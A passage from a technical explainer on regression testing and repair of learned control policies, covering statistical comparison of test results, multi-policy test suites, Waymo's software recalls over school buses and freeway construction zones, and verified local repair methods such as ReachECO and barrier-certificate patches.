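χ² = (c − b)² / (c + b) = (50 − 40)² / (50 + 40) = 100 / 90 ≈ 1.1

Two equally good policies would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in 20, so a value of 1.1 is no real evidence of an improvement. If the retraining had fixed 10 tests and broken none, the totals would have been the same but the value would have been 10, which is strong evidence.

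McNemar's test is not enough to decide whether to release the new policy, because it gives every test the same weight. If the 50 fixed tests are landings that used to end just beside the pad and the 40 broken ones are crashes, the new policy is worse, so the engineer has to look through the 40 broken tests. McNemar's test also requires the tests to be independent, and 40 failures that all start from nearly the same push may come from one fault.

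### When the test program changes

A test result can change even if the policy does not. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with V-JEPA 2, a world model from Meta that predicts how a video scene will develop. The study used 506 pairs of videos. One video in each pair shows a possible event, such as a barrier stopping an object, and the other an impossible one, such as the object passing through the barrier. The model passes if its prediction errors are lower for the possible video.

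Their method, TetraState, runs each pair under four settings, which differ in how much of the video the model uses to make its predictions. It then sorts the pairs by the number of correct results:

| Correct results | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 4 | Consistent pass |
| 3 | Pass that depends on the settings |
| 2 | Inconclusive |
| 1 | Failure that depends on the settings |
| 0 | Consistent failure |

Huo and colleagues changed only the program that tested the model. They first corrected a mistake in their own code, which had included meaningless zeros in an average. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 48.5%, but 11 pairs changed outcome, six for the better and five for the worse. Three of those five went from a consistent pass to a consistent failure.

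They then changed how the program divided each video for prediction. Accuracy rose to 51.1%, but 114 pairs got worse and 100 got better. The rise was misleading because accuracy leaves out inconclusive pairs, and there were now more of them. The number of pairs with mostly correct results fell from 228 to 226. Comparing only the majority result for each pair would have missed 43 of the 114 declines, such as those from four correct results to three.

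Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%, so V-JEPA 2 did no better than chance on these videos. A pair that changed from a pass to a failure is therefore weak evidence that anything valuable was lost. But the experiment shows that an average can hide many changes in individual results, and why engineers should record the versions of both the test program and the policy. The lander's simulator has also changed between versions, so an engineer should run the old and new policies on the same version of it before comparing them.

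### When the same test passes and fails

Huo and colleagues' tests give the same result every time under the same settings. The lander's engines vary at random, so one policy can pass a test in the morning and fail it in the afternoon. Suppose a suite has 100 independent tests and the policy has a 95% chance of passing each. The chance that it passes all of them is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. A team that releases a policy only after a perfect run would reject this one more than 99% of the time, even if the version already in use is no better.

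Tests can also appear to break by chance when the policy has not changed. If a policy has a 95% chance of passing each test and an engineer runs it twice, each test has a 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% chance of passing the first time and failing the second, and the same chance of the reverse. In a suite of 1,000 tests, about 48 will appear broken and about 48 will appear fixed. The 40 broken and 50 fixed tests in the earlier example could therefore have come from random engine variations alone. An engineer can estimate how many changes to expect by chance by running the old policy twice before testing the new one.

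A release rule for such a policy needs repeated runs and a threshold. For example, the team could run each test 20 times and require at least 15 passes. An unchanged policy would meet this requirement on all 100 tests about 97% of the time. If the chance of passing one of the tests had dropped from 95% to 50%, the rule would catch the drop about 98% of the time, but it would catch a drop to 80% only about 20% of the time.

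Raising the requirement to 17 passes would catch 59% of those smaller drops, but an unchanged policy would pass the whole suite only about 20% of the time. More runs would improve both figures, but the 15-pass rule already takes 2,000 runs instead of 100.

The most dangerous situations need their own limits, even though a single threshold for the whole suite would require less testing. If the team required 90 passes from one run of all 100 tests, an unchanged policy would succeed about 99% of the time, but a new policy could also pass while crashing every time after a hard push to the right.

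### Suites that outlast one policy

Old tests are useful only if they still challenge the new policy, and a suite tailored to one policy may miss the weaknesses of the next. Betten and colleagues' method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection, therefore uses a group of policies to choose the tests.

Each candidate test is a saved game state and a random seed, so every policy faces the same random events. All the policies in the group play from that state. The method keeps the test only if at least one passes, which proves that the situation is survivable. The test's difficulty score is the share of policies that fail.

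Choosing only the highest-scoring tests could fill the suite with near-copies of one hard situation, so the method sorts tests into a grid, much as MAP-Elites does, and keeps the most difficult test in each cell. One axis measures how much the policies' observations differ during their runs, and the other measures how confident the policies are in their choice of action.

Betten and colleagues tried the method on simplified versions of four Atari games, with more than 100 trained policies for each game. A policy failed a test if it lost the game within ten steps. The researchers started with failures that MDPFuzz had found in one policy, used 15 policies to select tests from them, and ran those tests on 20 other policies. The 20 policies failed these tests 5 to 17 percentage points more often than they failed tests selected with a single policy.

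The size of the problem depends on the game. In *Breakout*, the other policies failed only 23.5% of the time on failures selected with one policy, so most of those failures were specific to that policy. In *Space Invaders*, the figure was 87.7%, but about 62% of the candidates defeated every policy in the group, and many of these may have been impossible to survive.

The grid helped most in *Space Invaders*. Tests chosen only for their difficulty led to about two distinct observations each, compared with about 31 for tests from the grid. In *Breakout*, the grid's tests covered slightly less than the others.

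Difficult tests are less useful for regression testing, because only a test that the policy used to pass can reveal a regression. When Betten and colleagues also used the difficulty score to generate new candidate tests in the submarine game *Seaquest*, the 20 policies failed the resulting tests 91.7% of the time. A typical policy would pass about eight tests in 100, so only those eight could reveal a regression. The suite would be good at measuring improvement, but a team would also need easier tests that the current policy passes.

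### Storing rules instead of exact behaviour

A stored test needs an expected result that remains valid for later versions. For the lander, this could be a rule such as "come to rest on the pad without exceeding a set speed", which allows for different ways of flying. Programmers sometimes save a program's exact output instead, called a snapshot, and investigate any difference. A snapshot for the lander could contain all 300 engine commands from a good landing, but a new policy that fired one engine a step earlier would fail the test even if it landed just as well.

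*Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares snapshots and rules for language-model agents that rewrite their own skills, which are stored instructions and code for particular tasks. The underlying network does not change, so the experiment is evidence about what to store in a test, not about the effects of retraining.

For each skill, an AI model turns records of past successes and failures into eight tests. Some tests require a result equivalent to a verified answer, while others require a particular intermediate step or forbid a known mistake. Suppose an update improves how an agent ranks documents but drops the step that removes duplicates. If the test documents contain no duplicates, the answers will look fine, but a test that requires that step will fail.

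The system adopts an updated skill if it passes all its tests and immediately rejects one with many serious failures. Otherwise, the agent can try up to three times to repair the skill, and the system keeps the old version if every attempt fails.

Across 300 updates, skills that Yi and colleagues checked with rules passed 90.3% of hidden tests, compared with 71.0% for skills checked with exact snapshots. The hidden tests included reworded versions of the original inputs. Snapshots did about one percentage point better on the original inputs, but an agent in use will rarely receive exactly the same request twice.

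Using tests to reject harmful updates made the agents more accurate on old tasks but slightly less accurate on new ones. Averaged over 12 combinations of task collections and learning methods, the tests raised accuracy on old tasks from 42.6% to 52.4% and lowered accuracy on new tasks from 55.1% to 54.1%.

Keeping the tests fixed during a repair also helped preserve performance on old tasks. When the system wrote new tests for each attempted repair, 24% of the repaired skills it accepted performed worse on old tasks, compared with 9% when the tests stayed fixed. New tests may be easier, or may contain the same mistake as the version under review.

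An accepted update harmed a task covered by the tests 4% of the time and an uncovered one 18% of the time. Tests can also preserve old mistakes. When Yi and colleagues deliberately recorded faulty outputs as correct, the tests blocked 31% of correct fixes. Removing tests that contradicted a known correct answer reduced this to 8%. A robot's test suite could have the same problem if someone recorded an old policy's unnecessary detour as a required route.

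### Replacing one skill of several

Some robots have a separate network for each stage of a task, so an engineer can replace the grasping network without changing the parameters of the others. The update can still affect how well the robot lifts, because the lifting network has to start from wherever the new grasping network leaves the arm.

Qin and colleagues studied such updates on a simulated two-armed robot that puts a peg in a hole. The robot uses four networks in turn, for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. The researchers trained four versions of each network with different random seeds. Replacing any version with another for the same skill gives 48 possible updates.

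A complete test uses all four networks in order, while a solo test uses one network for the entire task. One reaching network succeeded in 88% of its solo runs, while none of the other 15 networks exceeded 32%. Switching a robot to that network raised its success rate in complete tests by 46 to 55 percentage points, and switching away from it lowered the rate by 31 to 59 points. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out across all the updates to the reaching skill, so anyone looking only at the average would have thought the choice of network hardly mattered.

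Qin and colleagues then used solo results to decide which updates needed a complete test. They accepted or rejected an update without one if the old and new networks' solo success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points. Otherwise, they tested the complete robot 100 times. They counted 24 of the 48 updates as regressions because those updates did not raise the complete robot's measured success rate.

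| Method | Correct decisions, of 48 | Regressions caught, of 24 | Updates given a complete test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Solo tests only | 36 | 13 | 0 |
| Solo tests, then complete tests if close | 39 | 15 | 24 |
| Complete test of every update | 36 | 12 | 48 |

Testing the complete robot every time missed half the regressions because this method accepted any drop smaller than 5 percentage points, while the definition of a regression allowed no drop. All 12 of its misses were small drops or ties. The combined method did better by rejecting three of these, which is too few to show that it makes better decisions. Its more convincing advantage is that it did about as well with half as many complete tests.

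The number of runs also changed the conclusion. In an earlier experiment with 30 runs per test instead of 100, decisions were correct 87.5% of the time when based on tests of the complete robot and 64.6% when based on solo tests. With 30 runs, each run changes the measured success rate by 3.3 percentage points, so few drops fell within the 5-point tolerance.

The savings depend on how often engineers can reuse a solo result. A new network needs 100 solo runs, as many as one test of the complete robot, so the method saves time only if several robots or tasks will use that network. The method also requires networks whose solo success rates differ, and they differed in only two of the seven tasks that Qin and colleagues considered. In four others no network succeeded alone, and in the remaining one every network did.

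Testing an update only when the new network acts very differently would take even less effort, but it would not have worked here. The best reaching network ranked third of four by how much its actions differed from the others', and the network that differed most succeeded in only 3% of its solo runs.

### Waymo's software recalls

Developers of driverless cars can build regression tests from past driving. If a car handles a junction badly, they can recreate the scene in a simulator, test the new software on it, and keep it for testing later releases. Jiang and colleagues point out that such tests are hard to maintain, because the sensor recordings and simulation logs may have to change along with the software. A recording can also become unrealistic once the new software acts differently from the old. If the car brakes earlier than it did on the road, a recorded vehicle behind it will drive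 into it unless the simulator lets that vehicle react.

Waymo's recalls show some of the faults that a company's checks can miss. Such a recall is usually a software update that the company reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

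Waymo traced the fault to its release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts the behaviour of other road users. An older feature makes the car move if it is blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and made it move. This is a regression of the kind Jiang and colleagues describe, in which a change to one part of a system alters what another part does. Waymo does not say whether the new prediction method involved retraining a network.

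The first known case occurred on 22 September 2025. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that the company's cars were passing school buses more often. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. Waymo wrote that the fix had undergone "successful validation" but did not describe the tests.

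Reports of illegal passes continued. According to The Robot Report, school officials in Austin, Texas, reported 19 in a letter, including five after Waymo had assured them that updates would solve the problem. Some of the cars involved in those five may not have had the fix yet, because installing it took 12 days. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) gives a total of 20 by early January.

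A later case had a different immediate cause, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a question about whether its signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Rerunning the September scenes would not have exposed this weakness. A test for it would have to include a wrong answer from the remote worker.

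In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had been adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator found that most of the incidents had occurred after November 2025. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, gives 19 reports from Austin and six from Atlanta. The Austin reports are probably not the 19 incidents in the Austin letter, because then at most 11 of the 25, fewer than half, could have come after Waymo's assurance.

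Waymo told St-Pierre's outlet or the public that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, as happened in the first known case. These counts are also given without the number of stopped school buses the cars met, so they cannot show whether the rate of illegal passes fell after the fix.

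Waymo had similar trouble with freeway construction zones. The Washington Times (2026) lists one incident near Phoenix on 11 April 2026, five on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards or may have failed to recognise the construction zone. According to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the company restricted freeway driving while it worked on an update.

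Waymo's cars were back on freeways by the autumn, and the problem returned. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. There were no collisions or injuries. In one November incident, a car briefly used the shoulder, trying to overtake police vehicles that were holding back traffic. An update that helps a car recognise cones and signs might not help there, so that incident does not prove that such an update failed on the scenes it was meant to fix.

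Waymo issued two recalls in November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed them by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed before filing the recall. The other was for the closed lanes. Waymo still had no software fix for that fault on 30 November and had instead stopped its cars from using freeways. Similarly, when its cars drove into standing water earlier in 2026, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a fix, according to NHTSA. Such restrictions leave the fault in place and reduce the service, but they do not change how the software drives on the roads it can still use.

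## Repairs that confine the change

An engineer repairing a controller can try to change its behavior only in the situations where it needs repair, much as Waymo's restrictions affected only freeways. These situations can come well before the failure.

Suppose a car is closing at 10 m/s on a slower one ahead and can brake at 5 m/s². To lose its closing speed, it needs

v² / 2a = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m

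If the gap is only 9 m, even full braking ends in a collision at about 3 m/s, so no patch to the controller's behaviour at 9 m can prevent it. If the controller makes ten decisions a second, the gap shrinks by a metre between decisions, and the last decision that could have prevented the collision came two steps earlier, at 11 m.

The state at 9 m belongs to the losing set, which contains the states from which no sequence of actions can avoid a later safety violation. For this car, these are the states where the gap is at most v²/2a, which is 40 m at 20 m/s. A rule that forbids only actions that cause a collision in the next step would not block any action until the gap was about a metre.

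### Protecting the starts that already work

Further training on examples near a failure gives no assurance about the rest of a policy's behaviour. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, therefore make preservation a condition of the repair. Let S(π) be the set of starting states from which policy π succeeds, and F(π) the set from which it fails. Their problem, Repair with Preservation, is to find a new policy π′ that does the following:

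maximise ∫ 1[π′ succeeds from s] ds over all s in F(π)

subject to S(π) ⊆ S(π′)

The integral measures how much of the failing set the new policy handles. The second line requires the new policy to succeed wherever the old one did. The problem always has a solution because the old policy itself meets this condition, although it repairs nothing.

One of their two examples is an underwater vehicle that scans a pipe and has to stay between 10 and 50 m from it for 30 seconds. The researchers divide the possible starting states, each a distance and a heading, into 2,000 small regions. They then use a program called Verisig to try to prove that every start in a region succeeds. Verisig never accepts a region that contains a failure, but it can fail to find a proof for a region that has none. They also run 100 random starts from each region to look for failures.

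The repair protects the regions with a proof and works through the regions with failures, beginning with those that fail by the least. Each run has a margin. For the vehicle, this is how far inside the limits it stayed at its closest approach to one of them, and it is negative if the vehicle crossed a limit. The search method, simulated annealing, adds small random numbers to the network's parameters and scores the result:

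score = average margin in the region under repair + λ × average log(margin) at protected starts

Here λ sets the weight given to protection. The logarithm is 0 for a margin of 1 m, −2.3 for 10 cm and −4.6 for 1 cm, so it acts as a barrier, lowering the score steeply as a protected start comes close to failing. The search keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, to escape local optima, but it rejects any change that makes a protected start fail. Each repaired region becomes protected too, and Verisig checks every region again at the end.

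The second example is the underpowered car, which has to reach the hilltop within a time limit. The table shows the number of regions before and after each repair.

| Task | Stage | Proof of success | No proof, no failure found | Failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle | Before | 141 | 963 | 896 |
| Underwater vehicle | After | 173 | 1,661 | 166 |
| Car on hill | Before | 366 | 11 | 523 |
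| Car on hill | After | 469 | 21 | 410 |

The method repaired 81.4% of the vehicle's failing regions and 23.5% of the car's, and every region that had a proof before the repair still had one afterwards. Without the protection, the same search repaired just as many of the vehicle's regions and more of the car's (36.1%), but 9 of the vehicle's regions and 29 of the car's lost their proofs. Gradient ascent, which follows the slope of the score instead of trying random changes, found no acceptable repair on either task.

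A region counts as repaired here if all 100 random starts from it succeeded, which is weaker than a proof. The method repaired 730 of the vehicle's regions, but the number with a proof rose by only 32.

The method also protects less than the formula requires, because it neither protects nor repairs the regions in the middle column. On the car task, it repaired 123 of the 523 failing regions, which should have left 400, but 410 regions failed afterward. The other ten must have come from the 11 regions with neither a proof nor a known failure. Lu and colleagues' claim that such a repair will not introduce new errors therefore holds only for the regions that Verisig could prove.

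Proofs are also slow. Verisig took an average of 33 minutes for each of the car's 900 regions, or about 12 hours for all of them on 40 processors. The researchers therefore ran it only before and after the repair, and relied on sampled runs in between.

Simulated annealing still changes parameters throughout the network. Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, changed the controller's actions directly. They divided the car's positions and speeds into 252 cells and tried random tables of actions until one got the car up the hill in time. They then moved each action back towards the original as long as the car still succeeded. The remaining differences are supposed to identify a minimal set of wrong actions that caused the failure.

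In one repair, this set covered 153 cells. A successful run has at most 110 steps, so it can pass through at most 110 cells, and at least 43 of the changes had no effect on it. The repair also deals with only one starting state, and the car may still fail from others.

### Using a failed proof to find the repair

Another method starts from a failed safety proof and works backwards to the decision that needs to change. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) call it ReachECO in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. The name refers to the engineering change orders that chip designers use to correct a finished circuit instead of designing a new one.

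ReachECO needs a controller that divides the possible states into a finite grid of cells and always takes the same action within a cell. Kresse and colleagues use Differentiable Weightless Controllers, which learn by gradient descent like ordinary neural networks but run as digital circuits made mostly of small lookup tables.

In outline, the method works like this:

```
boxes = all permitted starting states

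for each time step:
    next = every state reachable from boxes in one step
    if some box leads to an unsafe or losing state:
        look for safe actions from that box
        while there are none:
            go back one step and plan one step further ahead
            (if already at the start, give up)
        choose one action per cell that fits every plan so far
        return to the earliest step this change affects
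    else if next lies entirely inside boxes:
        stop, because the controller is safe for all time
    else:
        boxes = next
```

The forward part is reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the controlled system could enter. A box gives a range for each measurement. Suppose that in one box the gap to the car ahead is between 20 and 21 m, the closing speed is between 9 and 10 m/s, and the controller always brakes at 5 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the gap is between 19.0 and 20.1 m and the closing speed is between 8.5 and 9.5 m/s. The analysis also covers the time between decisions, so it cannot miss a collision that happens between two steps.

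The new box includes some states that no car can reach. A car closing at 9.5 m/s must have started at 10 m/s, so its gap is at most about 20.0 m, but the box also includes a gap of 20.1 m at that speed. The controller is safe if the boxes never include an unsafe state, but it may still be safe if they do, because that state may be one that no car can reach.

When a box leads to an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for another action there. In the braking example, no action helps at a gap of 1 m, so it goes back one step and looks for a plan that stays safe for two steps. Because one box can lead to several others, the plan has to provide for each of them. A two-step plan from box B₀ requires

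an action a₀ that is safe from B₀, and

for every box B₁ that can follow, an action a₁ that is safe from B₁

ReachECO keeps going back until it finds such a plan or reaches the start. Long plans take a lot of computation to find, because 11 possible actions allow 1,331 sequences of three steps and about 26 billion of ten. ReachECO therefore records the parts of the losing set it finds. If every action from a box leads only to losing states, that box is losing too, and later searches can stop there.

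On a version of the braking task with gaps of up to 30 m, learning the losing set in this way cut the average time for verification and repair from 163 seconds to 29 seconds. When Kresse and colleagues instead supplied the exact losing set from the braking-distance formula, verification and repair took 3 seconds.

Plans for different failures can conflict. One may require the car to steer left in a cell where another requires it to steer right, but the controller can take only one action there. ReachECO treats each plan as a constraint and gives all of them to a solver, which looks for a set of actions, one per cell, that satisfies every constraint and stays close to the original controller. If none exists, ReachECO goes further back for some of the failures, for example to find a route that avoids the disputed cell.

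The result is a patch:

π′(x) = π₀(x) + Σ g_q(x) Δ_q

Here π₀ is the original controller, Δ_q is the correction for cell q, and g_q(x) is 1 if state x lies in that cell and 0 otherwise. The circuit already compares each measurement with the cell boundaries, so the patch reuses those comparisons to look up the correction and add it to the output. In every other cell, the output is unchanged. An earlier method, REASSURE, similarly repairs ordinary networks by attaching small patch networks that correct the output around the faulty regions.

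### Why a local patch needs a wider check

A patch that changes the action in one cell can still change everything that happens afterwards. Suppose a patch makes the car brake when the gap is 12 m, so that at 11 m the car is closing at 9.5 m/s instead of 10. It may then enter a cell that it never reached before the repair, where the unpatched action may be to accelerate. ReachECO therefore repeats its analysis from the earliest step that a repair could affect.

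After an exact patch, unlike after retraining, engineers can skip the old tests that never entered a patched cell, if they recorded which cells each test visited. Every action in those tests would be the same as before, and so would the outcome, provided that the random events were also the same. Programmers can likewise skip tests that never call the February function. Tests that did enter a patched cell have to run to the end, because the new behaviour may cause a failure long after the car leaves that cell.

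Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, face the same difficulty when a new obstacle appears on a site where a vehicle already has a safety proof. Their proofs use a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is at most 0 at every permitted start.
- B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
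- After each step from a safe state, B is at most λ times its previous value, where λ is between 0 and 1.

A run that starts at or below zero therefore stays there and never becomes unsafe. To deal with the obstacle, the method draws a box around it and finds a new certificate for the inside of the box, changing the policy there if necessary. It keeps the old policy and certificate outside the box.

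Two certificates that each work in their own region may not work together, because a vehicle could leave the box in a state that the old certificate does not cover. Lv and colleagues therefore use reachability analysis to find the states in which the vehicle crosses the border, and check that the value stays low enough on the way in and on the way out. The proof requires this check even though the repair is local.

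The local repair succeeded in every case on four control tasks, with five new obstacles each time. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded, the local repair was 17.3 times as fast on average. The repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward than the originals, though some loss is to be expected when a vehicle has to go around obstacles.

### What the guarantees assume

If ReachECO returns a controller, its soundness theorem guarantees that no run from the permitted starts will enter an unsafe state, either for a set number of steps or, if the boxes have stopped spreading, forever. The theorem assumes that the equations describe the real system and that the box calculations include every state the system could reach. If the road is wet and the brakes are weaker than in the equations, the proof no longer applies. In tasks with a goal, the proof also ends when the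 system safely reaches it.

The completeness theorem guarantees that ReachECO will find a repair if some controller on the same grid could pass the same box analysis, including its checks against the losing states found along the way. The guarantee holds only if ReachECO tries every available action at every point and the solver never runs out of time. Kresse and colleagues call such an exhaustive search "largely aspirational". In the experiments, ReachECO chose from short lists of actions, such as 11 levels of acceleration or full braking alone, so the guarantee covers only controllers built from those actions and the original controller's actions.

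If ReachECO fails, the task may still be possible. A safe controller may need a finer grid or an action that was not on the list, or the boxes may be too conservative to prove that controller safe.

### Cruise control with and without retraining

In the main experiment, a car follows another travelling at constant speed. Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers, which crashed in 12% to 33% of 1,000 test runs. After the repair, all five had a proof of safety for all time and none crashed in another 1,000 runs. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Avoiding the 2,000-point penalty for each crash accounts for only about a third of that rise.

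The table compares repairs that all had access to the exact losing set. Actions range from −1 to 1, where 1 is full braking.

| Repair method | Controller | Time | States with a changed action | Average change | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Lookup tables | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 | Yes |
| Supervised retraining | Lookup tables | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 | Yes |
| Supervised retraining | Ordinary network | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 | Yes |
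| Patch networks (REASSURE) | Ordinary network | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 | No |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because both methods repaired the same type of controller. Half of the retraining data were failing states labelled with full braking as the correct action, and half were safe examples from the original controller. Retraining still changed the action almost everywhere, and the average change was nine times as large as with ReachECO. Both repaired controllers are safe, but an engineer who had checked the original's comfort or fuel use would have to redo those checks from the beginning for the retrained one.

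The last two rows involve a different network, which crashed in 12.7% of its runs before repair, about half the average for the lookup-table controllers. It needed less correction, so its 1.2% is not evidence that patch networks are more precise than ReachECO. There is no proof for the patched network because the verification program could not handle its structure, and the 88 seconds cover only the repair.

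The share of changed states can also be misleading because it counts any difference in output above one millionth, and retraining an ordinary network shifts its output slightly in many states. Measured by average change, the retrained ordinary network did no worse than ReachECO.

When the methods were given only the fact that collisions are unsafe, and not the losing set, ReachECO took 19 seconds and changed 12.6% of states. Training the ordinary network for 200,000 more steps of reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping a distance, changed 41.4% of states, and every resulting controller still had crashes.

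The car's strong brakes make the task easier than real driving. It can brake at 100 m/s², about ten times as hard as a good road car, so at a closing speed of 10 m/s it can stop within half a metre. With realistic brakes, the losing set would be much larger, and ReachECO would have to search further back to find the decision to change.

### A clean record without a proof

In another experiment, a simulated car had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 runs, but the reachability analysis could not certify it because by the third step one of the analysis's boxes overlapped an unsafe state. ReachECO took 42 seconds to change the steering in 39 of the controller's 40,000 cells, and the new version passed.

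Kresse and colleagues give two possible explanations. The controller may have had a real but rare fault, since 1,000 clean runs don't rule out a failure rate of up to 0.3%. The overlap may instead have been in the part of a box that no car can reach, in which case ReachECO corrected a controller that was already safe. Some of the changed cells hardly ever appeared in the test runs, which fits both explanations.

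An engineer could check whether an alarm is real by dividing the suspect box into smaller ones. Smaller boxes contain fewer unreachable states, so a false alarm should eventually disappear, while a real fault would remain and lead to a specific starting state from which the car crashes. For this car, making 39 small patches was probably less work than checking whether they were necessary. But the check would matter if the patches made the ride worse.

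A controller with a proof can also fail in tests. Kresse and colleagues trained three controllers to dock a spacecraft without exceeding a speed limit that falls as the craft approaches. ReachECO certified the second controller, without changing it, for starts in a square region on one side of the dock. In 1,000 runs from a full circle around the dock, the same controller broke the speed limit 4.4% of the time. The proof is correct, but it covers only starts inside the square region.

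The third docking controller had real faults inside the region, and only 75.9% of runs that started there were safe. ReachECO repaired it by changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. In 2025, no entrant in a yearly verification competition certified even a smaller region for this task, but they were analysing an ordinary network, which is harder.

### Few dimensions, known equations and a special controller

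These tasks are small, with two state variables for cruise control and four for each of the other two. A repair took seconds for cruise control and between 15 and 65 minutes for docking, where the analysis followed the craft for more than 850 steps. With more variables, the boxes include more combinations that cannot occur, and the excess can build up from step to step until almost everything looks reachable. The size of the grid is a lesser obstacle, because ReachECO examines only the cells that the craft might enter, out of nearly 700 million in the docking controller.

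The method also needs equations for how the system moves. These equations are simple for a car following another in a straight line. For the lander, they would have to describe its legs hitting uneven ground, and each box would have to allow for every possible variation in engine thrust. For a robot arm that works from camera images, nobody has equations that predict the next image.

The repair also requires a lookup-table controller. Kresse and colleagues report that such controllers have learned to make a simulated humanoid walk about as well as ordinary networks do, so this restriction may reduce performance only slightly. But a company that already has a large network cannot patch it this way. It would first have to train a new controller, and repair is supposed to avoid training from scratch.

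Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, apply a similar idea to city driving by giving up some of the certainty. They freeze the original driving policy and add a correction behind a gate:

π_r(s) = π(s) + g(s) δ(s)

The gate g opens only in states where the original policy would eventually crash the car but a correction δ can still return it to states that the original policy handles safely. The gate stays closed in the losing set, where no correction would help, and closes again once the car has recovered.

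This repair reduced safety incidents by 48% in 1,708 simulated scenarios based on real traffic. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the safe and recoverable states are known exactly. In practice, neural networks estimate both, so the gate may stay closed when it should open. Some of the remaining incidents may have come from such errors, and others may have been unavoidable.

### Policies that engineers can edit

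Patches confine a repair to part of a controller, but the rest remains unreadable. In *Kintsugi*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem for high-level decisions by writing the policy as a knowledge base, a structured collection of facts and rules that a simple program carries out. A language model reads records of failed runs and proposes edits, but it does not choose actions once the policy is in use.

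One example comes from ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks. An agent carries an object to a cabinet and repeatedly tries to put it inside, although the cabinet is closed. The repair is one new rule:

```
rule: OpenGoalRecep
if:   the task is to put an object somewhere
      and the agent is holding the object
      and the agent is at the destination
      and the destination is closed but can be opened
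then: open it
```

Before this rule enters the policy, a program checks that it has the correct form and refers only to conditions and actions that exist. The system then runs two sets of tests. The edit has to raise the success rate on the tests for the fault, or leave it unchanged and improve a second measure, such as the number of invalid actions. It must not lower the success rate on a protected set of other tests, such as putting objects into cabinets that are already open. If the edit lowers that rate, the system restores the previous version and keeps the rejected edit in a log.

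Adding a rule to the program is close to ordinary software practice, and it also requires regression tests. The program checks its rules in order of priority and uses the first one that applies, so a new rule near the top can override an old one that worked.

Cao and colleagues began with no rules and added 13 in three rounds:

| Round | Skill added | Games solved before | Games solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
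| 1 | Picking up and placing objects | 0 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| 2 | Using a light | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| 3 | Cleaning, heating and cooling | 0 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

No round made the policy fail at a type of game that an earlier round had solved. This was easier to achieve than it sounds, because each round added rules for tasks the policy could not do at all. Correcting a rule that several tasks already share would be more likely to cause a regression.

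The three groups total 134 games, the same number as in the set on which Cao and colleagues report the final score of 100%. If the language model also worked from failures in those games, the score shows that the rules fit them but is weaker evidence of how the rules would handle new games.

The same approach solved 98.3% of runs on a set of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks and 68 of 75 on a harder set. In these experiments, the rules received the exact positions of objects from the simulator and could use ready-made movement skills. A physical robot would probably need neural networks for both, and those networks could have all the faults that the rules avoid. If the network that controls the gripper makes it hold a cup too loosely, an engineer can add a rule to make the robot pick the cup up again, but no rule will correct the grip.
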